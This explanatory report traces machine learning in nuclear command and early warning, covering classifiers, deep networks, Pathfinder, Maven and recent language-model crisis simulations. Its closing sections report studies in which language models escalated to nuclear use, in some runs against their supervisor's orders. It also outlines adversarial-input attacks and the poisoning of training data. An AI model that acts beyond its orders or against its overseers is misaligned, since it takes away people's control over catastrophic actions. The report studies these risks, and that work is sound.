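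In the trained classifier, speed counts in favour of a missile and brightness counts against it. The negative weight for brightness should worry an engineer, because a missile that has just left its silo is very bright and still fairly slow. With a brightness of 1.0 and a speed of 0.2, it would score −0.14 and the program would reject it. The error comes from the training examples, not the arithmetic, because the brightest object in them happened to be a reflection. More examples could correct that. But if a meteor had the same brightness and speed as a missile, no choice of weights could separate them, and someone would have to think of another feature, such as how long the object stays visible.

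A small neural network calculates several such scores, applies a nonlinear function to each, and combines the results in another layer. It can therefore learn that brightness suggests a missile at low speed but makes one less likely at high speed. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained such networks to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock of roughly the same shape. They described each of 208 echoes by 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. In one series of tests, they trained the networks on half the echoes and tested them on the other half. A network that could only weight and add the 60 numbers averaged 73.1 per cent correct, while one with a middle layer of 12 units averaged 90.4 per cent.

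That is a clear improvement, but the echoes came from only two objects, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform on a different mine on a different seabed. Speech recognition, another part of Strategic Computing, also struggled in unfamiliar conditions. By late 1989 the Sphinx system, which learned statistical patterns from recorded speech, recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy. According to Roland, however, the programme's systems could not yet cope with noise or with speakers under stress, both common in war.

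### Why nuclear command kept its hand-written rules

Public sources don't establish whether any classifier that learned from data was used in NC3 before 2011. Later evidence suggests that such systems were rare, if they existed at all. The 2024 SIPRI paper still describes early warning as relying on rule-based AI. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, report some reluctance to put machine learning into NC3's core computers because of the possible threats to them.

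Limited computing power is part of the explanation, but a smaller part than it might seem. Borning notes that NORAD's largest computers were designed in the mid-1960s, a 1982 congressional report called them "dangerously obsolete", and the Air Force planned to replace them in 1988. They could not have run a network that worked on whole infrared images. But Gorman and Sejnowski's 12-unit network needed fewer than 1,000 multiplications to classify an echo, and the missile example above needs two multiplications.

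The shortage of training examples was harder to overcome. There were few recorded missile launches, and no real examples for the more important judgement of whether a country is under nuclear attack. A classifier trained on simulated attacks would have learned the engineers' own assumptions, which they could have written as rules instead.

Military testing also favoured rules. Borning describes a typical contract as requiring a test for every item in the specification, and he recommends repeating the old tests after each change. A hand-written rule usually corresponds to a testable item. For a learned classifier, the specification can set a maximum error rate but cannot list what the program should do with each input. Retraining can change every weight at once, so the new version may fail on a case that the old one handled correctly. Avin and Amadae explain that developers can examine the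 learning algorithm, but with many current methods they can't examine the learned behaviour as closely as they could examine a set of rules.

This objection applies much less to the simplest classifiers. An engineer can understand a classifier with three weights more easily than an expert system with 1,000 interacting rules, so someone who wanted predictable software might reasonably have preferred the classifier. The lack of training examples was probably a greater obstacle to using such simple classifiers.

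Until networks could learn features directly from images, classifiers were also limited to the features people had thought to measure. A specialist can say that speed matters, but may recognise a missile's plume in an image without being able to list what distinguishes it from a sunlit cloud.

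## 2012 to 2022: deep learning replaces hand-designed features

A deep network can learn to tell a missile's plume from a sunlit cloud without anyone listing the differences. Researchers had worked out the training method by the 1980s, but they lacked the labelled images and computing power to make it work well on photographs. By 2012 they had both, and within a few years they had largely stopped designing features for image recognition by hand. Armed forces soon used the new networks to search drone video, but were much slower to bring them into nuclear warning.

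### How a network learns its own features

A deep network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the answer to the next layer. In most image networks, each first-layer unit receives the pixels from a small patch of the image. The computer applies the same weights to every patch, so a pattern learned in one part of the image can be detected in the others. After training, early layers usually detect edges and spots, and later layers combine these into textures and shapes. The last layer converts the result into probabilities.

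The weights start at random values, and the computer adjusts them by gradient descent. For each training example, it calculates the network's answer and then a loss, a number that is large when the answer is badly wrong and close to zero when it is right. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

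A single unit is enough to show how training creates a feature. Suppose it receives the brightness of a hot spot, $x_1$, and of the background next to it, $x_2$, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$h = \max(0,\ a x_1 + b x_2) \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2h-1)}}$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and $p$ is the estimated probability of a missile. Both weights, $a$ and $b$, start at 0.5. Training would normally adjust the 2 and the 1 as well, but this example keeps them fixed to shorten the arithmetic.

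The first example is a missile against a dark background, with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. The unit's output is 0.55, which makes $p$ about 0.52. For a missile the loss is $L = -\ln p$, or 0.64, and its slope for the weight $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (p-1) \times 2 \times x_1 = -0.475 \times 2 \times 0.9 \approx -0.86$$

The slope is negative, so raising $a$ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.5, $a$ rises to 0.93, and the same calculation gives a new $b$ of 0.60.

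The second example is a sunlit cloud that is bright all over, at 0.9 and 0.8. The network gives it a 0.84 probability of being a missile, and the correction lowers $a$ to 0.18 and $b$ to −0.07. After ten rounds with the same two images, $a$ is about 1.3 and $b$ about −2.0, and the network gives the missile a probability of about 0.65 and the cloud 0.27.

Because the second weight has become negative, the unit responds to bright spots on dark backgrounds, so it measures contrast even though nobody designed it to. Training the perceptron of the previous period could only change how much speed and brightness counted, whereas training this unit produced a new measurement. A real network adjusts millions of weights at once, and most of the measurements it learns have no name.

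### The ImageNet result

The result that convinced researchers came from a yearly competition using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph from 1,000 categories. The error rate is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

| Entry | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
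| 2011 winner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 runner-up | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 winner | Deep network | 15.3% |
| 2014 winner | Deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 winner | Deep network | 3.6% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner. It had 60 million weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. To reach the 15.3 per cent error rate, they had first trained some of their networks on extra images. With only the competition's photographs, the error rate was 16.4 per cent. That was still about ten points better than the results from hand-designed features, which had improved by 2.4 points in a year and then stalled. Most of the leading teams had switched to deep networks by 2013.

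The 2015 winner made fewer errors than a practised person, who got 5.1 per cent of a sample wrong. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, whereas the images a system would have to classify in war would not.

Networks also kept growing. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the computation used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with about every 20 months before that. Military users could buy computing power, but they still needed labelled examples. This favoured tasks where data was plentiful and people could correct mistakes, and most such tasks are far removed from a launch decision.

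### Maintenance and network defence

Predictive maintenance uses past sensor readings and repair records to estimate which part will fail next. Mishra and Reiner list it among the uses of machine learning in NC3 but name no such system in service. They cite research at an Army laboratory that trained "classical" algorithms, which suggests early machine learning more than deep networks. GAO reported in December 2022 that the US armed services had made only limited progress with predictive maintenance in general.

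For network defence, a program learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it. The fullest public survey is *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) by CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US government. Its table of American, Russian and Chinese uses, completed in 2022, gives a probability for most entries. CNA thought it "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent) that the United States was exploring machine learning to monitor and protect NC3 networks. The evidence was a general's remarks on network defence and a Navy security programme. "Exploring" in this table means serious consideration without concrete steps, so this was a proposal, with no stated class of algorithm. Mishra and Reiner described the benefits again in 2025 without naming a system.

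Caution is also warranted because, according to SIPRI, making a learned detector harder to deceive often makes it worse at recognising new kinds of attack.

### Satellite images and Project Maven

Deep learning suited image analysis much better. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a deep network to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. The network proposed candidates for people to review, and the search took 42 minutes. Analysts without the network needed about 60 hours to reach similar accuracy, around 90 per cent. This was an experiment, and the sites were fixed and had a distinctive layout.

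Mobile nuclear missiles, which SAPE was reportedly meant to target in the 1980s, are harder to find. CNA judged it "almost certain" that the United States was pursuing machine learning to recognise their launchers in images. It inferred this partly from Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in April 2017 to analyse drone video in the war against Islamic State. Maven used deep networks to pick out vehicles, people and buildings, and was in service by the end of 2017. Google, one of the contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested.

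Maven was useful but recognised objects much less accurately than people did. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and that Maven's accuracy could fall to about 30 per cent in snow.

It has since grown into the much broader Maven Smart System, which combines sensor and intelligence data in a single interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results. The Joint Staff and the combatant commands use it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics and budgeting. The system has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Many of them presumably never use the image recognition.

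UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports a claim by defence officials that Maven helped US forces identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. That is about one every three minutes. The figure shows the system's speed in a conventional war, but not how many of the identifications were correct.

None of this means that Maven is part of nuclear command. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project in its early years, said in 2019 that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, "but there is one area where I pause", referring to nuclear command and control.

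### Pathfinder

Pathfinder came closer to nuclear command and control, because NORAD, which used it, also runs missile warning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, started the project to classify objects in the air and predict threats faster. The prototype took a little over a year. It was in service by early 2021, and C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021) quoted NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, as saying "We're using it today".

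Earlier software had discarded most of what the radars received, and NORAD's regional sectors passed much of the rest to one another by telephone. Pathfinder combines the raw radar data with data from other military, commercial and civil sources and applies machine learning to it. It can draw on more than 300 sensors. Defense Daily reported VanHerck as saying that about 98 per cent of the data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars across the Arctic, had gone unanalysed. Most raw radar data is noise, so this figure doesn't measure the share of threats that NORAD had missed.

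NORAD tested Pathfinder on records from April 2015, when a man landed a gyrocopter on the lawn of the US Capitol. (C4ISRNET reported that he landed on the White House lawn.) No single system had detected the aircraft at the time, but Pathfinder found it easily in the combined data. This is good evidence that the sensors had recorded more than anyone was using. It is weaker evidence of how well Pathfinder works, because the engineers knew what they were looking for and the published account omits the number of birds, balloons and false tracks that Pathfinder also reported.

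The head of the Defense Innovation Unit said that Pathfinder had cut "minutes" from the roughly 12 that operators have to decide about a suspected air attack. Mishra and Reiner describe it as part of the warning system for incoming nuclear weapons. That is true for bombers and cruise missiles, but Pathfinder's published uses concern objects in the air and do not show that it assesses ballistic missiles. Its exact algorithm class is not public. Host confirms in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that Pathfinder uses raw radar data, which would suit a deep network, and that the five-year contract is worth up to $100 million.

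US Central Command later used Pathfinder's algorithms to identify drones in the Middle East, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. At home, hand-set rules remained important. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, NORAD widened the speed filters on its radars, which let it examine more of the data and detect more small, slow objects. The change also produced more false threats. Fighters shot down three of the objects in three days, and President Biden later said they were probably private or research balloons.

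### False tracks and launch detection

Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning works on data from missile-warning satellites. It appears to be the false-track classifier that Space Systems Command described in 2023. Reim specifies in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the 80% reduction in false tracks applies to satellites in geosynchronous orbit.

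In January 2024 John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET that the software compared each object with profiles of characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude. That sounds like early machine learning, although a deep network could have measured the shape. No public source confirms that the software entered service, so it is safest to describe it only as tested.

Stengel also said that the program would still show doubtful tracks to the operator, who would decide. This prevents the program from silently deleting the track of a real missile. But if someone still has to look at each doubtful track, marking 960 of every 1,200 false alarms as doubtful saves much less work than removing them.

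The program sorts tracks that other software has already produced. SIPRI's description of early warning as rule-based refers to that earlier step, launch detection, and Mishra and Reiner repeat the description almost word for word. SIPRI's source is CNA, which says only that it is unclear whether the United States has gone beyond "classic AI" for tactical warning. Apart from the history of SAGE, CNA's evidence that classic AI was in use was an author's visit to the early-warning radar on Cape Cod in January 2014, so all three publications rely largely on that visit.

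The description was probably right in 2014, but it may now be out of date for the satellites. In September 2025, the Space Force accepted new missile-warning software under a programme called FORGE. Space Operations Command did not mention AI in its announcement, but the contractor, SciTec (2025), said the software had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and could detect stealthier threats sooner. In a later release, SciTec said it applies machine learning to sensor data in real time. Contractors have a commercial reason to advertise AI, and SciTec did not specify in either release whether a learned model or a fixed rule first declares a launch.

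The squadron that accepted the software mainly follows regional events. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders expects FORGE to support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock national warning only by early 2027. On this evidence, learned models of an unknown class probably do some of the processing in American missile warning, and they may soon help process the warning that reaches a president.

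CNA had less evidence about Russia and China. It thought Russia was very likely adding AI to its warning radars, and that there was a roughly even chance China was pursuing AI for early warning.

### When the data change

Stengel expected to retrain the false-track software whenever a country modified a weapon or introduced a new one. An Air Force experiment shows how a program can fail when it isn't retrained for new conditions. In December 2021 Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One that a target-recognition program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at an angle. The Air Force then tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who called the program "confidently wrong", blamed the training data.

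Distribution shift can be less obvious when accuracy is reported only as an average. Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a deep network to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images taken before 2013. It was right 59.7 per cent of the time on new images from the same years. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was 53.0 per cent overall, but only 32.3 per cent in the worst of the world regions they tested.

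A warning system's owner can also cause the shift by changing its sensors. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of a type first launched in the 1970s. The Space Force is adding sensors in lower orbits, which view a missile at a different distance and angle. Hypersonic weapons also change the targets, because they are dimmer and can manoeuvre. A fixed threshold also needs resetting for a new sensor, but an engineer can calculate the new value from background measurements. A network needs new labelled examples, or evidence that the old ones still apply.

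Training on far more images has reduced the problem but not removed it. An Vo and colleagues (2025) tested leading general-purpose models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a three-striped sports logo with a fourth stripe added. The models counted almost perfectly in the ordinary pictures but were right only about 17 per cent of the time in the altered ones, usually because they gave the familiar number. Newer models may well do better on those pictures. In missile defence, the Pentagon said in a September 2026 request for new software that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep threat models current (Peck 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

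A reliable confidence score would reduce the danger, because an operator could disregard the doubtful answers. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017) found that, in a test with 100 categories of image, a 110-layer network's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Dividing the network's final scores by a single well-chosen constant cut the gap to about 1.3 points. But Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that this correction works much less well when the data differ from the training data, which is when an operator would need it most.

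### Inputs altered to deceive

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. The attacker uses the same slopes as gradient descent, but changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone. Each change can be too small to notice because the effects add up. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the network's final score, and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. The total change is

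$$50{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 5$$

That is enough to lower a score from 2.2 to −2.8, which reduces the probability of a missile from 90 per cent to 6 per cent. Real networks are more complicated, but the same arithmetic works on them for small changes to the input.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on small colour photographs in ten categories. Their network classified 95.2 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but only 3.5 per cent after an attack that changed each colour value by at most about 3 per cent of its range. Training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 45.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 87.3 per cent. A warning system with the same trade-off would make more mistakes in daily use to gain protection against an attack that might never happen.

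Defences have improved since. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent accuracy under a similar attack and predicted that larger networks would level off at about 90 per cent. They estimated that people's accuracy would level off there too, because some of the attacked images no longer resemble their original category. Attacks are also getting easier to mount. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent try to break published defences, and it broke 13 per cent of those taken from real research. AI agents have since become much more capable.

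An enemy would normally have to change what a satellite observes, because it could not edit the satellite's pixels. Anish Athalye and colleagues (2018) showed that changing an object can fool a network that classifies ordinary photographs. They printed a toy turtle with a pattern that made the network label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. Doing the same with a missile's exhaust would be much harder, because the enemy would have to control its brightness and shape over several minutes of flight, and would need the network or a good imitation of it to practise on. Poisoning the training data might be easier for a state, because it chooses how its own test missiles fly and knows that other countries record them.

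### Why opacity matters

A network can be accurate for a bad reason that its accuracy score does not reveal. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 per cent of one system's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the other's. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so a network could do well at finding pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.82 on images from a third system.

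With an expert system, an engineer could have looked for a rule that mentioned the hospital. Here the shortcut was spread across millions of weights, and the researchers found it by testing the network somewhere else. Methods for examining networks directly are improving. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal steps a language model took to reach its answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is real progress on a problem that once looked hopeless, but certifying a warning system would require far more.

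Some Russian and Chinese experts share American officials' concern. SIPRI cites researchers at Russia's defence ministry who regard poor transparency and robustness as a major constraint on AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese experts who see untrustworthy systems as an obstacle for their military.

### No real attack to learn from

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the training data a neural network would most need does not exist. Test launches provide some of what is missing. They yield sensor recordings of real exhaust plumes in real weather, and each launch adds a correctly labelled example. Recent wars have added many launches of shorter-range missiles, some in large salvos.

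But countries usually test long-range missiles one or a few at a time, from a small number of known sites, and often after giving notice. A network trained on such launches could learn to recognise the test site, much as Zech's network could recognise the hospital. It might then give a low score to a missile launched from a submarine or a truck. The launch rule in the earlier expert system had the same gap, but anyone who read the rule could see it. An enemy might also fly its missiles differently in war and attack the satellites first.

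Simulation can supply the missing cases in any quantity, such as 200 missiles at once, an unusual trajectory, or a raid with half the sensors blinded, but even good simulations differ from reality. Yi-Hsuan Tsai and colleagues (2018) tested how well networks could outline objects in photographs of German streets. A network trained on real streets scored 65.1 out of 100, and one trained on scenes from a realistic video game scored 36.6. Adapting the second network to unlabelled real photographs raised its score to 42.4. Simulated images are more useful when combined with real ones. Stephan Richter and colleagues (2016) found that training on game images plus a third of a set of real photographs gave better results than training on the whole real set alone.

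Missile detection is fairly well suited to simulation, because engineers understand rocket exhaust and ballistic flight well and can check their models against test launches. They have no similar way to check a model of how a government behaves once it has decided to attack. CNA notes that the same act can mean different things in peace and in war. A massive cyberattack in peacetime might look like the start of a nuclear conflict, but in a war that has already killed thousands it could be a step down from missile strikes. A model trained on peacetime data might miss the difference and recommend a nuclear response.

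A network trained to judge whether a nuclear attack was under way would also have a problem with its labels, because every real example is labeled "no". The loss on each example is then $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of an attack, and training can bring it close to zero by making $p$ tiny for every input. The network would classify every day in the archive correctly but miss any attack.

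Engineers could add simulated attacks to the training data and label them "yes". Since all the "no" examples would be real, the network could get a perfect score by learning to tell simulated data from real data. It would then answer "no" in an actual attack, because the data would be real. Simulating quiet days and false alarms as well would remove this shortcut, but the network would still learn the engineers' assumptions about an attack. A simpler classifier would also learn these assumptions, but they would be harder to find in the network.

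## 2022 to 2026: language models approach nuclear decision support

The deep networks of the 2010s each did one job. A network that found missile sites in satellite images could not read a radar report or draft a message. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could ask one model to summarize or translate a stack of reports, list options or write a working computer program. Military staffs, including nuclear staffs, do a great deal of this kind of work.

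Language models can write a plausible page about a nuclear crisis without having processed sensor data from one, because they learn from histories, memoirs, doctrine and novels. This also seemed to avoid the shortage of examples, but apart from the bombings of 1945, the nuclear attacks described in those texts never happened.

### One model, many tasks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of token $i$ is

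$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

Lowering a language model's temperature makes its answers more repeatable, but they can still depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Suppose a staff officer gives a model some warning reports and asks for a one-word recommendation, and the only plausible answers are "wait", "disperse" and "threaten", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the model recommends "threaten" about 9 per cent of the time. If the officer rewords the request in a way that raises the score for "threaten" by 1, that share rises to 21 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the same rewording raises the share from under 2 per cent to about 11 per cent.

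To let a model operate software, a developer gives it a list of commands it may write. Another program carries out each command and returns the result as text. A model connected this way could look up the state of the forces, run a targeting program, compare the results and draft a page of options. DART, which scheduled transport, and Pathfinder, which combined air tracks, could not do each other's work.

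This breadth creates a new dependence. If one model summarises the satellite alert, the radar report and the intelligence file, a single fault can distort all three summaries. An officer who compared them would then lack an independent check, much like one who compared the two false reports that came from NORAD's multiplexer in June 1980.

### What American commanders have said

The public record does not establish that any language model is in service in American NC3, but commanders have been fairly open about what they would like. In October 2024, General Cotton of US Strategic Command said his command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that used AI, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). In his speech, as published by U.S. Strategic Command, he also said the command was exploring "all possible technologies" to modernise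 NC3 and move its older systems to modern computing equipment.

A month later Cotton gave an example. If a president described what he wanted done, Cotton said, he would have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how. Cotton would rather ask for a couple of minutes and return with options. He also wanted help with reconnaissance products and with keeping track of his own forces. He ruled out anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the missiles.

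A two-hour delay would be too long after a warning of incoming missiles, so Cotton was probably thinking of planning during a slower crisis or a war already under way. DARPA started SAPE in 1988 for this kind of planning. A language model could help with parts of it that would have been difficult for software like SAPE, such as turning a president's loosely worded request into a list of constraints. Cotton did not say what kind of algorithm his command was developing.

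At a 2025 symposium, Air Force and Space Force officers described other uses for AI. Major General Ty Neuman wanted it to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He said signals would be going in many directions and no operator could tell which routes an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cyberattacks. None of these jobs requires a language model, and the officers were describing a future system.

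Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, because corrupted data could make the AI's output wrong. This fits awkwardly with his first argument, since an operator who cannot work out which route is safe is poorly placed to reject the software's choice. The harm is probably limited, because a bad route would delay or lose a genuine order but would not create a false one. Still, a lost order is one of the two failures that "always/never" is supposed to exclude.

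Strategic Command has a wide remit, so a useful tool could spread to many parts of its work. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025) lists nuclear operations, NC3 operations and missile threat assessment among the command's responsibilities. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernised NC3 and replaced its missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

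In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was not rushing to put AI into nuclear operations, despite the impression these statements could give. They wrote that such work was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some progress continued, and they gave cybersecurity for NC3 as their example. In 2022, CNA had found only serious interest in that use, so the work seems to have advanced, although Scharre and Depp name no product or class of algorithm.

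Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, gives a similar account of priorities in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He says nuclear specialists in the government asked why they should take up AI when they still had to decide how many weapons the country needed and manage its large modernisation programmes. The same discussion describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Giving AI a low priority slows its adoption, but AI software can still arrive as part of a general upgrade.

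### The September 2026 request for threat software

The clearest recent plan for software close to nuclear warning came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that started Pathfinder. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, calls for tools that keep an up-to-date picture of space and missile threats. The software would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and assign events to particular countries, weapons or patterns of behaviour.

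New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but must also handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. A large missile raid could cause such a burst, so the software would face its heaviest load in the situation for which it had the fewest real examples.

Nobody can review an alert in two seconds, so an analyst could check it only after it had reached the screen or the software had sent it directly to another machine. The Defense Innovation Unit wants both kinds of output, with alerts suitable for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A commander could therefore change the amount of human checking without buying different software.

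As sensible safeguards, the request also requires companies to show where the data came from, attach confidence scores, make the software's reasoning transparent and document their training data for the government. A language model's written explanations might formally meet the transparency requirement without showing how the model reached its output.

This is still a proposal. It allows methods ranging from computer vision to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, but it does not mention language models or nuclear command. Peck presents it as a missile-defence project, while Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear early warning. Both readings are reasonable because the same satellites and radars serve both purposes. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a production contract without another competition.

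### How other military software could affect nuclear command

Language models could also reach nuclear staffs through systems built for conventional war. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and command posts of all the armed services. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI is central to the plan's work on interpreting data, and that integrating NC3 is one of its five lines of effort. They also expect defence contractors' partnerships with AI companies to bring the most advanced models into existing military tools.

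The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' statements that the US military is adding AI to "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and disable the missile before it leaves the ground. The evidence is suggestive but does not establish which algorithms are in use. If the argument is right, promises about who launches American weapons would not address much of the danger. A wrong prediction could lead to a conventional or cyber attack on another country's nuclear forces, and that country might respond as though a first strike had begun.

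Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in a conventional war, the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, and gives the example of a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike on 28 February left over 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The case is a reason to ask who checks the underlying information, but this evidence does not prove that an algorithm selected the school.

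### The other nuclear-armed states

Public evidence of language models in any other country's NC3 is even thinner. Most of it consists of official promises.

China publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it has published little about its nuclear command software. The same month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's open Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence questions. ChatBIT was an experiment and has no known nuclear role.

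*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has also endorsed human control in some form. Russia inherited Perimeter, a much older and simpler automated system, and it fears a strike on its leaders more than the United States does. The ChinaTalk discussion argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. That is a judgement about Russia's incentives and does not show that Russia is using language models to automate its chain of command.

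Britain promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI its strategic systems use. France joined Britain and the United States in a similar promise that year. Britain relies entirely on submarines, and France mainly on submarines with some aircraft, so both could wait out a false alarm more safely than a country that fears losing its missiles in their silos. They therefore have less reason to adopt software just to save a few minutes.

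Jensen and colleagues count India and Pakistan among the seven states that have endorsed human control. Missiles could travel between the two countries in minutes, which might make faster warning software attractive to both. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states not on the list. Israel could hardly make such a promise without admitting that it has nuclear weapons.

### Language models as national leaders

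Since researchers cannot observe language models in nuclear staffs, they have tested them in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used one model at a time to run eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country's agent chose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, messages, cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes. Another language model described the consequences.

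The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, all five escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models showed violent or nuclear escalation in rare runs. GPT-4-Base was the most violent, which is some evidence that this training helped.

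Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, including o1 and o3-mini, which were trained to work through problems step by step. In some simulations, the models deployed nuclear weapons against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed nuclear simulation so far. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

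On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave them numerical values up to 1,000 for his analysis, but the models received only verbal descriptions. The simulation represented technical faults and unauthorised acts by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and informing only that model. At least one such accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

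The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each model occupied 14 of the 42 leaders' seats.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

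Some publicity oversimplified the results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) opens with the claim that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. In Payne's paper, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a category that starts with alerts and posturing and doesn't include using weapons.

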